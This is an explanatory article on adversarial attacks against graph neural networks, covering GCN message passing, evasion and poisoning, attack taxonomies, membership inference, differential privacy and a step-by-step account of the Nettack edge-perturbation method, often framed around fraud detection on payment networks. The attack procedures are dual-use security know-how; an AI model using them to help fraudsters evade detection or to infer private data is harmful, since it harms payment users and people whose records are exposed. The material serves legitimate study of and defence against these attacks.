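# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks, from evasion and poisoning to privacy leakage

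## How a graph neural network computes, and where an attacker can act

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data about things and the connections between them, such as accounts and payments, papers and citations, or atoms and chemical bonds. For each thing, it computes a short list of numbers, called a representation, from the attributes of that thing and its neighbours, and it bases its predictions on these representations. Payment companies use GNNs to look for fraud, social platforms to recommend friends, and chemists to predict the properties of drug molecules.

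An adversarial attack on a GNN is an attempt to make it fail or leak information. Some attackers tamper with the graph so that the model gives wrong answers. Others leave the graph alone and use the model's answers to copy the model or to learn private facts about the data behind it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented what they called the first study of tampering attacks on graphs whose nodes carry attributes, and found that a few changes could significantly reduce classification accuracy. Tampering and leakage both depend on how a GNN mixes information between neighbours.

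### A payment network as two matrices

In a payment network, each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that have exchanged money. Each node has features, such as the account's age or its number of payments last month. *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of this kind from the Chinese service WeChat Pay, with 441,640 users and 110 million related transactions. About 0.33% of the users are fraudsters.

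Two matrices store the edges and features. For $n$ accounts, the adjacency matrix $A$ is $n \times n$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if accounts $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per account and one column per feature. A node's degree, its number of edges, is the sum of its row in $A$.

Using $A$ is worthwhile because a criminal account can look ordinary on its own. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes an experiment with the Bank of England on 1.8 million synthetic accounts and 308 million transactions. Analysis across the whole payment system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts than they would have otherwise. None of the three best models was a GNN, so the result supports using network-wide data but not any particular way of processing it.

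### Message passing and the GCN layer

Most GNNs work by message passing, a scheme that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out as a common description of at least eight earlier models. In each round, every node $v$ adds up messages from its neighbours and then updates its own representation:

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v).$$

Here $h_v$ is the current representation of $v$ (at the start, just its features), $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ holds any edge features, such as the amount paid. Training determines the functions $M$ and $U$, which are the same at every node. Neighbours have no natural order, and the sum is the same in any order. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that after $L$ rounds a node's representation depends only on the nodes within $L$ steps of it.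 Two rounds therefore bring in an account's counterparties and their counterparties.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is the version that attackers and defenders study most. One layer is

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W).$$

- $H$ has one row per node and holds the current representations. In the first layer $H = X$.
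- $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own features stay in the mix. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, counting that extra edge.
- $W$ is a matrix of weights, learned in training and shared by all nodes, which recombines the features.
- $\sigma$ is an activation function applied to every entry, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
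- $H'$ holds the new representations, which go into the next layer.

The normalisation sets $\hat{A}_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge or are the same node, and $\hat{A}_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the nodes' degrees, so a connection has less weight when the nodes it joins have higher degrees.

Kipf and Welling's standard model stacks two layers and ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities:

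$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

Row $v$ of $Z$ is the posterior of node $v$, its vector of class probabilities. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ until the posteriors of the labelled nodes fit their labels. Training requires few labels. Kipf and Welling used 20 per class, about 5% of the nodes, on Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers in seven classes that nearly every attack paper uses.

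### One prediction by hand

Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, describe a close relative of the GCN layer that takes the plain average of a node and its neighbours. Suppose account $a$ has a single feature with value 0.2 and one neighbour, $b$, whose feature is 0.6. The average is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.6}{2} = 0.4.$$

Let the weight be 1, and let a positive score mean class "plus" and a negative score class "minus". The prediction for $a$ is "plus". The GCN formula gives the same number here because both accounts have degree 1, which makes every entry of $\hat{A}$ one half.

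Of that 0.4, 0.1 comes from $a$ itself and 0.3 comes from $b$. Three quarters of the score therefore comes from an account that the owner of $a$ may not control, and one badly chosen edge can be enough to flip the answer. Each neighbour has less influence when an account has more of them. In a plain average over an account and its 99 neighbours, each has a weight of 1%. This fits the observation in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) that high-degree nodes are typically harder to attack.

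### Homophily, or why averaging helps

Averaging with neighbours is a good idea only if neighbours are informative. Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a class or have similar features, and graphs with little of it are heterophilic. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) measures homophily as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class:

$$\gamma_h = \frac{|\{(i,j) \in E : \phi(i) = \phi(j)\}|}{m},$$

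where $E$ is the set of edges, $\phi(i)$ is the class of node $i$ and $m$ is the number of edges. A value near 1 means strong homophily.

The ratio can mislead when one class dominates. If 0.33% of accounts are fraudulent and edges are placed at random, about 99.3% of edges still join accounts of the same class, even though the edges carry no information. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) therefore warns against comparing raw ratios across datasets and recommends an adjusted version. It also notes that one graph routinely contains both homophilic and heterophilic neighbourhoods, which a single average hides.

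The assumption can fail in fraud data. Fraudsters on WeChat Pay build up normal-looking payment histories and commit fraud only occasionally, at random times. Yang and colleagues put the similarity between fraudulent and honest users there at 83.2%, against 41.8% in an older Amazon dataset. They also compared a GCN with a plain neural network that uses each node's own features and ignores the edges, measuring both by AUC, which is 50 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. On YelpChi, where they say most fraudsters use this camouflage, the plain network scored 82.4 and the GCN 60.3. On the larger WeChat Pay test, the plain network scored 83.5 and the GCN 76.0. The GCN did better on BlogCatalog, scoring 88.1 against 58.2. Using edges can therefore worsen a model's performance as well as improve it, even before anyone has designed an attack on that model.

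### What the model predicts

GNNs serve three main tasks, which differ in what gets the label.

Node classification assigns a class to each node, for example by labeling each account "fraudulent" or "honest". Usually only some nodes have known labels, and the model predicts the rest. Most of the attack literature is about this task.

Link prediction estimates whether an edge exists, or will exist, between two nodes. A common method multiplies the two nodes' final representations entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Friend recommendation is a familiar example.

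Graph classification gives one label to a whole graph, for example by labeling a molecule as toxic or non-toxic. The model combines all the node representations into one vector by taking their sum, average or maximum, then classifies that vector.

### Whether the test nodes are there during training

In transductive learning, the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. In Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora, for example, all 2,708 papers and their citations take part in training, and the model then predicts the unknown classes. In inductive learning, the test nodes arrive after training, as when a payment company has to score a newly opened account. Hamilton and colleagues built GraphSAGE for this case. It learns how to combine the features of a node's neighbourhood, so it can process a Reddit post or an entire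 protein network that was absent from training.

The learning setting determines which attacks make sense. A poisoning attack changes the graph or labels before training, and an evasion attack changes the graph after training. Zügner and colleagues argue that evasion is not realistic in the transductive setting because the test nodes are part of the training data, so the owner will train the model on the manipulated graph.

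Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion from the defender's side with a very simple proof. Suppose the whole clean graph is available at training time and only the attacker changes it later. The defender can then store the clean graph and use it in place of the graph that comes with each query. No attack has any effect, and accuracy on clean data does not drop. This defence is perfect by the usual measure but would be useless for a graph that grows.

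A GNN can learn the same trick in real training. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible GNN on attacked versions of Cora, giving the unlabelled nodes labels that an earlier model had guessed from the clean graph. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attack. They attribute this to the model memorising which features went with which guessed label, so that it could ignore the edges. Memorisation is no longer enough when new nodes appear at test time, which is why *EvA* (2025), a paper on evolutionary attacks, runs its main experiments inductively.

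Transductive tests are still common. Ngo and colleagues use one set-up for both attacks. They train on the clean graph, change the graph around a target node, and record whether the trained model now misclassifies that node (evasion). They then retrain on the changed graph and check again (poisoning). The evasion figure measures how sensitive a trained model is to altered edges, but it is much weaker evidence that a defence works, since the defence may only have memorised the answers. An attacker who wants to add new accounts after training also needs a model that accepts them.

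### The life of a deployed model

Yang and colleagues report that WeChat Pay first screens every user with blacklists and fixed rules. For those who pass, the company builds networks from logged activity and runs the model on them. Experts review the users with high risk scores, and their verdicts go into a historical database. The team uses this feedback to update the model and the rules.

Any such system has four stages, and each gives an attacker different opportunities. While the company collects the graph, an attacker can open accounts, make payments or fake profile details, and can read the raw records if the storage leaks. During training, tampered records and false labels in the data affect the weights and can plant a hidden trigger for later use. Once the weights are stored, an attacker with access to the file can copy or alter them. When the model answers queries, an attacker can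 change the graph around an account shortly before the model scores it, or send queries and collect the posteriors.

The leaks are plausible. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note that the personal data of more than half a billion Facebook users appeared on a hacker forum in 2021, and that owners often release trained models to third parties themselves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of the life cycle, along with the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

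In practice the stages affect one another. According to the description of WeChat Pay, experts see the accounts that the model flags. A fraudster who evades the model therefore probably evades the experts too, and the next update doesn't correct the mistake.

### Why graphs are not like images

Many of the methods for attacking neural networks come from image classification, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. The attacker chooses the direction of each change using the gradient (the slope of the model's error with respect to each pixel).

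An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change it by a small amount. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. *EvA* shows cases in which the gradient misjudges the effect of a flip, and in which flipping several edges together has a different effect from flipping them one at a time. Trying every combination is impractical, because Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes whose edge an attacker could add or remove, and nearly seven trillion ways to choose two of those pairs.

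A small change is also harder to define. Zügner and colleagues cap the number of changes and require the degree distribution to stay plausible. A cap on the total alone can be loose. Gosch and colleagues calculate that 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, comes to 798 changes. The average node there has fewer than six edges, so this is enough to replace many neighbourhoods entirely.

The second difference is that nodes depend on each other. An image classifier processes each picture separately, so altering one does not affect the prediction for another. In a GNN, a change at one node alters the predictions for others within reach of the message passing. Adding an edge in a GCN also changes the weights of existing edges, because it raises the degree of the nodes at both ends. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from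 the nodes the attacker controls. In their example, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another account that he cannot modify. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, give a simpler example of a borrower who disguises a poor credit risk by adding a friendship link. Dependence could also have made GNNs more robust, since each prediction draws on several nodes, and Zügner and colleagues treated the question as open before they ran their experiments.

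The same dependence leaks information. In the worked example, account $a$ would score 0.2 with no neighbour and scores 0.4 with $b$ attached. Anyone who knows the averaging rule and $a$'s feature can tell from the score that $a$ has a neighbour, and someone who also knows $b$'s feature has good reason to suspect that it is $b$.

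## How attacks are classified, and where privacy attacks fit

The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* classifies tampering attacks but not privacy leakage. Sun and colleagues posted it in 2018 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* in 2023, by which time it covered more than 100 papers on attacks and defences. Each paper had its own mathematical formulation, which made comparison difficult, so Sun and colleagues proposed a single formula for the attacks.

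### One formula for tampering

For a single graph $G$, the formula is

$$\max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(c_i, \hat G),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_j \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(c_j, G'),\, y_j\big).$$

The second half is the owner's ordinary training. The weights $\theta^*$ minimise the total loss on the training examples $c_j$ when the model sees the graph $G'$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label $y$. The first half is the attacker's search. $\Phi(G)$ is the set of altered graphs that the attacker can produce, and the attacker picks the graph $\hat G$ on which the trained model $f_{\theta^*}$ has the highest loss for the targets $c_i$. (The hat marks an altered graph here and has nothing to do with the normalisation in $\hat A$.)

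Evasion and poisoning differ only in $G'$, the graph the owner trains on. In evasion, $G'$ is the clean graph $G$, so the attacker faces fixed weights. In poisoning, $G'$ is the altered graph $\hat G$, so the attacker's changes also affect the weights.

In the earlier example, account $a$'s score is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, multiplied by a weight of 1. Suppose an attacker can add one edge, either to an account with feature −0.5 or to one with feature −1.2. The first edge lowers the average to 0.1, so the prediction stays "plus". The second lowers it to about −0.13 and flips the prediction to "minus", so the attacker chooses the second. A poisoning attacker also has to anticipate how the model will change when the owner retrains it on the altered graph. If $a$ is a training example labeled "plus", training might settle on a negative weight, which would make the score positive again.

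Retraining can also help the attacker. Ngo and colleagues ran Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues, on Cora, limited to one change. Averaged over four GNNs, it succeeded on 26.65% of targets as evasion and 32.56% as poisoning. On Squirrel, a heterophilic dataset, the best attack's success rate rose only from 53.07% as evasion to 55.6% as poisoning.

Bahi still uses this formula, defining an attack as a search for the graph within a budget that most increases the loss. But the formula fits some kinds of tampering poorly. It treats the labels $y_j$ as fixed, so it excludes attacks that falsify training labels. Maximising the loss also doesn't express a backdoor attacker's other aim, which is for the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

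### How the survey sorts attacks

Sun and colleagues classify attacks along six axes, including the stage (evasion or poisoning) and the task. The same formula describes an attack on node classification, link prediction or graph classification, depending on whether the target $c_i$ is a node, a pair of nodes or a whole graph.

The type of perturbation determines what $\Phi(G)$ contains. An attacker may add, remove or rewire edges, add or remove nodes, or change features. Sun and colleagues require the result to stay close to the original, $\mathcal{Q}(\hat G, G) < \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{Q}$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Most papers measure distance by counting changed edges. Besides their condition on the degree distribution, Zügner and colleagues let the attacker add a feature to a node only if it tends to occur with features the node already has. Sun and colleagues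 point out that most papers check only one such measure, so a defender who used another might notice the attack. For graphs that change over time, they suggest basing the budget on how much the graph normally changes. That seems sensible for a payment network, where a hundred new edges may be routine for a shop but very unusual for a pensioner.

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) extends this axis, arguing that earlier attacks overlooked the text attached to nodes, such as a paper's abstract. An attacker can edit this text instead of the numerical features that a model derives from it.

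The survey also separates attacks on a model from attacks on data. In the first group, the attacker looks for the changes that hurt a particular model most, usually with gradients but sometimes with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). In the second, the attacker has the data but knows too little about the model to target it, and so makes changes that should disrupt many methods. For instance, rewiring a few edges between communities can make an algorithm miscount the communities. Sun and colleagues also classify backdoor attacks as attacks on data. This is probably the least useful axis, because it largely overlaps with the one based on what the attacker knows.

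Sun and colleagues classify attacker knowledge separately. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its gradients. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, typically the training data and labels, and a black-box attacker can only send queries. Sun and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most dangerous when they work, because more people can carry out an attack that requires less knowledge.

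Their remark that most papers study only white-box attacks is out of date. In 2022, Dai and colleagues listed nine works on privacy attacks against GNNs, eight of which included a black-box attack. Among tampering attacks, the one in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) needs no access to the victim's gradients. The paper also classes gradient attacks as black-box when the attacker computes the gradients on a surrogate model. Others would call some of these grey-box, since training a good surrogate may require the victim's training data.

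An attacker can poison a model without knowing anything about it. For example, someone who opens accounts on a payment network may alter the data for the fraud model's next update, even with no knowledge of that model. Sun and colleagues also write that a black-box attacker generally cannot poison a model, but this confuses an attacker's knowledge with the ability to change data.

The last axis is the attacker's goal. An availability attack lowers the model's overall performance, while an integrity attack makes it fail on a few chosen targets with little effect on the rest. Sun and colleagues consider availability attacks easier to detect when they are carried out by poisoning, presumably because an owner who tests a newly trained model would notice the general drop in accuracy.

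According to the OECD's summary, the NIST taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025) sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy, and places privacy attacks alongside evasion and poisoning. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev describes an availability breakdown as disruption of timely and reliable access to the model, and an integrity violation as incorrect output. A general fall in accuracy could therefore count as either, so different authors may use the two terms differently.

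### What a privacy attacker maximises

A privacy attacker need not change the graph at all, so $\hat G$ has no role. The attacker observes the model's outputs, adds outside knowledge and estimates a secret. The secret $s$ might be whether a person was in the training data, whether two people know each other, or someone's age. Write $O$ for the model's answers to the attacker's queries and $K$ for what the attacker knew beforehand. The attacker looks for a guessing procedure $\mathcal{A}$ that is right as often as possible, and the leak is the improvement over the best procedure $\mathcal{B}$ that never uses the model:

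$$\text{gain} = \max_{\mathcal{A}} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(O, K) = s] \;-\; \max_{\mathcal{B}} \Pr[\mathcal{B}(K) = s].$$

The subtraction matters a lot for graphs, because homophily makes much private information easy to guess. *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a social network in which men's ages are public and women's are private. Friends tend to be of similar age, so anyone who can see the network can estimate a woman's age from the ages of her male friends. If an attack on a model only matches the accuracy of this estimate, the attacker has learned nothing from the model.

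*Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks that infer hidden personal attributes with ordinary methods for filling in missing values. Attacks with black-box access to the GNNs generally did not reveal significantly more than those methods did.

Model extraction fits the same scheme, with the model itself as the secret. Because a copy can be more or less faithful, fidelity replaces the probability of an exact match.

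### Membership inference, step by step

Membership inference is the best-known privacy attack, and the others are usually compared with it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a GNN trained on a social network of COVID-19 patients. Anyone who can tell that a person was in the training data learns that the person had COVID-19.

He, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, attack a GNN in three steps.

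1. The attacker obtains a shadow dataset, a graph similar to the victim's training data, and splits its nodes in half. The attacker trains a GNN, the shadow model, on one half only.
2. The attacker queries the shadow model about all the nodes. Here the attacker knows which nodes were members, so these answers can train a second model, the attack classifier, to tell members from non-members. Its input is just the two largest probabilities in each posterior.
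3. The attacker queries the victim about the person of interest and gives the two largest probabilities to the attack classifier.

The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. A posterior of 0.97 and 0.02 would suggest a member, and one of 0.55 and 0.30 a non-member. He and colleagues found that the attack worked better on models that overfit more, as measured by the gap between their performance on training data and on new data. When queries included the neighbours, the attack's accuracy was 0.637 on a social network from LastFM, where the gap was 0.164, and 0.700 on the citation graph Citeseer, where the gap was 0.261.

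Members and non-members were equally common in these tests, so random guessing would score 0.5. On Cora, the attack on a GraphSAGE model scored 0.754 when the attacker sent only the target's own features, but only 0.671 when the attacker also sent everything within two steps of the target, even though the model classified papers better with this information. According to He and colleagues, this may be because a non-member's neighbourhood can contain members, which make the model's answer look more like its answer for a member. Combining both queries gave 0.767.

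The attacker's shadow data does not have to come from the same dataset as the target model's. The combined attack on the Cora model still reached 0.775 when the shadow data was Citeseer instead of Cora. Low-degree nodes were more exposed, apparently because the model averages their features with fewer others. Their predictions are also typically easier to change, so they tend to be the most vulnerable to both families of attack.

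### Overfitting or structure?

Researchers disagree about how much overfitting explains. Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, concluded that the main cause of leakage in GNNs is the additional structural information. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, tested this by varying which edges the attacker could supply to the same trained model. Khosla measured membership advantage, the share of members that the attack correctly identifies minus the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. (With equal numbers of each, He and colleagues' accuracy of 0.754 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.51.)

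Supplying the edges between training and test nodes raised test accuracy and shrank the gap between training and test performance, but the attacker's advantage could rise or fall independently of that gap. The correlation that He and colleagues found is real, but a small gap does not guarantee that a GNN hides which nodes it was trained on.

Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out what an ideal attacker should do with the neighbours. In a slightly simplified form, the odds that node $v$ was a member are

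$$\frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{non-member})} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \cdot \frac{e^{-S_\theta(v)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-S_{\phi_k}(v)}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability of membership before the attacker looks at the model, $\theta$ is the victim model and $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are shadow models. The signal $S$ is the model's loss on $v$ plus the change in the losses of nearby members when $v$ joins the graph. The attacker does not know which neighbours were members, so the full attack averages over plausible guesses.

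Without the neighbour term, $e^{-S}$ is the probability that a model gives to $v$'s true class. If the victim gives 0.90 and the shadow models average 0.20, the ratio is 4.5. The probability that $v$ is a member is then about 82% if half of all candidates are members, but about 4% if only 1% are. An attack that does well in a balanced test may therefore reveal little about a particular person in a large population.

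For this reason, Lassila and colleagues also report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of non-members. In their tests, the older classifier-based attacks did no better than guessing on the larger, harder datasets. Their own attack, which uses the neighbour term, did better on those datasets with only four or eight shadow models. The results that He and colleagues got on small citation graphs therefore don't reliably show whether attacks will succeed or fail on large ones.

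These studies all use inductive models. He et al. call membership inference trivial in the transductive setting because every node is already in the training graph.

### Differential privacy

One defence is to return only the predicted label, without the class probabilities. On Cora-full, a larger version of Cora, this cut the accuracy of He and colleagues' attack from 0.767 to 0.537. However, honest users also lose access to the probabilities, and the defence isn't guaranteed to stop a more sophisticated attack.

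Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. A randomised procedure $M$, such as training with added noise, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of outputs $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. (Dai and colleagues write the reverse, which must be a slip, since with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ the outputs would not depend on the record at all.) The term $\delta$ allows a small probability that the stricter guarantee fails.

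The definition of differential privacy limits membership inference. Let $D$ contain the target and $D'$ omit it, and let $S$ be the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "member". With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who mislabels 1% of non-members as members can identify at most 2.7% of members. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the bound is 148%, so it does not restrict this attacker.

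For a graph, we also have to define a record. Edge-level privacy hides a single edge, and node-level privacy hides a node together with all its edges. Node-level privacy is harder to provide because removing a well-connected node changes the sums at all its neighbours, and hiding those changes requires more noise. Zhang and colleagues describe a GNN that adds noise to these sums, and another in which users add noise to their own features and labels before sending them to the company. The second approach, local differential privacy, helps when users do not trust the company. Neither approach stops tampering, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an adversary can insert false data to spoil the results.

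Auditors often use a successful membership attack to establish a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. Khosla proves that this method does not carry over directly to inductive GNNs, because the guarantee concerns the same graph with and without one node, whereas an experiment compares members with other nodes that may have different neighbourhoods. For instance, if researchers collect their data by following contacts from person to person, well-connected people are more likely to be included. An attacker who knows this can guess some memberships without querying the model.

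### Disagreements over names

*Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) counts both tampering and leakage as adversarial attacks, while *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses the term only for tampering. The main surveys also use different categories for privacy attacks.

Zhang and colleagues list four types of privacy attack: model extraction, graph structure reconstruction, attribute inference and membership inference. Dai and colleagues also list four, but they treat attribute inference as a form of reconstruction and add property inference, which means learning facts that are not recorded as features, such as the ratio of women to men in a network. Zhang and colleagues define attribute inference as inferring the "properties" of the training data, although their examples are personal features such as gender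 and age. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (2024) puts attribute and property inference under a single heading.

The classification of link inference is even less settled. Zhang and colleagues describe the same attack both as reconstruction and as membership inference for edges. Both descriptions are defensible, since an edge is part of the graph's structure and also a record in the training data. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) further distinguishes the privacy of individual edges from that of the graph's overall structure.

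It is easier to classify privacy attacks by the information the attacker wants. In link inference, this is whether two nodes are connected; in attribute inference, a hidden feature of one node; in property inference, a fact about a whole group or graph; and in graph reconstruction, the full set of edges. The table uses these definitions, and "confidentiality" there means the property that privacy attacks harm.

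| Attack | What the attacker changes or observes | Access needed | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes edges or features after training | Ability to alter the input graph; knowledge from white-box to black-box | Integrity or availability |
| Injection | Adds new nodes and their edges, before or after training | Ability to create nodes; knowledge from white-box to black-box | Integrity or availability |
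| Poisoning | Changes the graph or labels before training | Ability to alter training data; often a surrogate model | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Plants a trigger in training, then adds it to an input | Ability to alter training data and later inputs | Integrity |
| Tampering with weights | Changes the stored model | Access to the model file | Integrity or availability |
| Attacks on fairness or explanations | Changes training data or inputs | Ability to alter the graph | Integrity of treatment across groups, or of the explanation |
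| Membership inference | Observes the posterior of a node or graph | Queries, usually with shadow data | Confidentiality of training data |
| Link inference | Compares the posteriors of two nodes | Queries; features, known edges or shadow data help | Confidentiality of edges |
| Attribute inference | Observes posteriors or representations | Queries or released representations, with some known attributes | Confidentiality of features |
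| Property inference | Observes the representation of a whole graph | Released representations and shadow graphs | Confidentiality of group facts |
| Graph reconstruction | Observes representations, or uses the weights and labels | Released representations or white-box access | Confidentiality of the whole structure |
| Model extraction | Observes answers to many queries | Queries and a graph to query with | Confidentiality of the model |

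An attacker can also use one type of attack to prepare for another. Dai and colleagues note that model extraction, in which the attacker builds a copy of the target model, can be a first step toward both privacy and tampering attacks. An attacker who could only send queries to the original model can compute gradients on the copy.

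## Evasion attacks, which change a graph after training

Take account $a$ again, with feature 0.2 and one neighbour at 0.6. The plain-average model gives it a score of 0.4, so the prediction is "plus". If an attacker adds one edge to an account with feature −2, the score becomes

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.6 - 2}{3} = -0.4$$

and the prediction flips to "minus". The model's weights are the same as before. Only the input has changed, which makes this an evasion attack.

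Now suppose $a$ has nine neighbours at 0.6. Its score starts at 0.56, and the same edge lowers it only to about 0.33, so the prediction stays "plus". The attacker would need three such edges to flip it. In a single GCN layer, a neighbour with few connections also has more influence on $a$ than a well-connected one with the same features.

### The margin, and the search over edges

With more than two classes, the attacker needs a measure of how close a prediction is to changing. The usual one is the classification margin, the probability of the true class $y$ minus the highest probability of any other class:

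$$M_v = Z_{v,y} - \max_{c \neq y} Z_{v,c}.$$

If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 and the other two 0.20 and 0.10, the margin is 0.50. A negative margin means the model is wrong. Many attacks compute the margin from the scores before the softmax instead, which doesn't change its sign.

The attacker looks for the graph within the budget that gives the lowest margin. If only one change is allowed, a computer can test each of the 2,707 possible edges of a paper in Cora. With five changes, there are more than a quadrillion combinations, and attack methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying them all.

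### Nettack: a simpler model and a greedy search

Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, replaces the victim model with a surrogate simple enough that the attack can compute exactly how each change to the graph affects the surrogate's scores. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN with the ReLU removed, so its two weight matrices merge into one matrix $W$. The scores are then $\hat{A}^2 X W$, where $\hat{A}^2$ contains the weights with which features travel between nodes over two steps.

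1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph.
2. List every change to an edge or a feature that the constraints allow.
3. For each change, compute how far the best wrong class would be ahead of the true class at the target $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq y}\,[\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vy}.$$

4. Make the change with the highest value, update the graph, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

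Step 3 is fast. An edge change doesn't affect $XW$, so only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ needs updating, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry in constant time. The score is linear in $X$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of a feature change. It doesn't give the exact effect of flipping an edge, and when they compared the two, even the signs sometimes disagreed. Nettack's weakness is that it greedily takes the best single change each time, so it can miss two changes that only work together.

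The constraints are meant to keep the altered graph plausible. For edges, Nettack fits a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$, to the node degrees before the attack, to those after it, and to both sets pooled. With $\ell$ for the log-likelihood of each fit, it accepts a change only if

$$\Lambda = 2\,(\ell_{\text{before}} + \ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}) < 0.004.$$

This is a strict threshold. Two samples that really came from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

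The features of Cora-ML record which words occur in a paper's abstract. Nettack adds a new word only if it is plausible alongside the words already there. It picks a random word from the abstract, then a random word that occurs with it elsewhere in the data, and the probability that this second word is the new one must exceed a threshold. Without this rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models, although neither word had appeared in those classes of papers before. With the rule, its changes to neural network papers involved words such as "bayesian" and "inference".

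In the main experiment, the budget was the target's degree plus two, enough to cut all of the target's edges and add two new ones. On Cora-ML, the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. Connecting targets to random nodes of other classes lowered it only to 61%. Zügner and colleagues retrained the models on the altered graph, so these figures strictly measure poisoning. Direct attacks also succeeded against almost every target when the weights stayed fixed.

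The 1% figure depends on the generous budget and on the choice of targets. Zügner and colleagues targeted the ten nodes with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and twenty chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues say this selection may under-represent high-degree nodes. Nettack succeeded far less often in their own tests, which used one change and a broader set of targets.

### Attacking through a neighbour

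Nettack can also attack a node either directly or indirectly. In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own edges or features. In an indirect attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, and the effect reaches the target through message passing.

This example uses two rounds of plain averaging with no activation function. Accounts $a$ and $b$ have features 0.2 and 0.6 and share an edge, and $a$ ends with a score of 0.4. The attacker has an unconnected account $c$ with feature −2. Attaching $c$ to $a$ gives $a$ a final score of −0.3. Attacking indirectly, by attaching $c$ to $b$ instead, lowers $b$ to −0.4 in the first round. In the second round, $a$ averages its own 0.4 with that −0.4 and gets 0, which is on the boundary between the classes but not across it.

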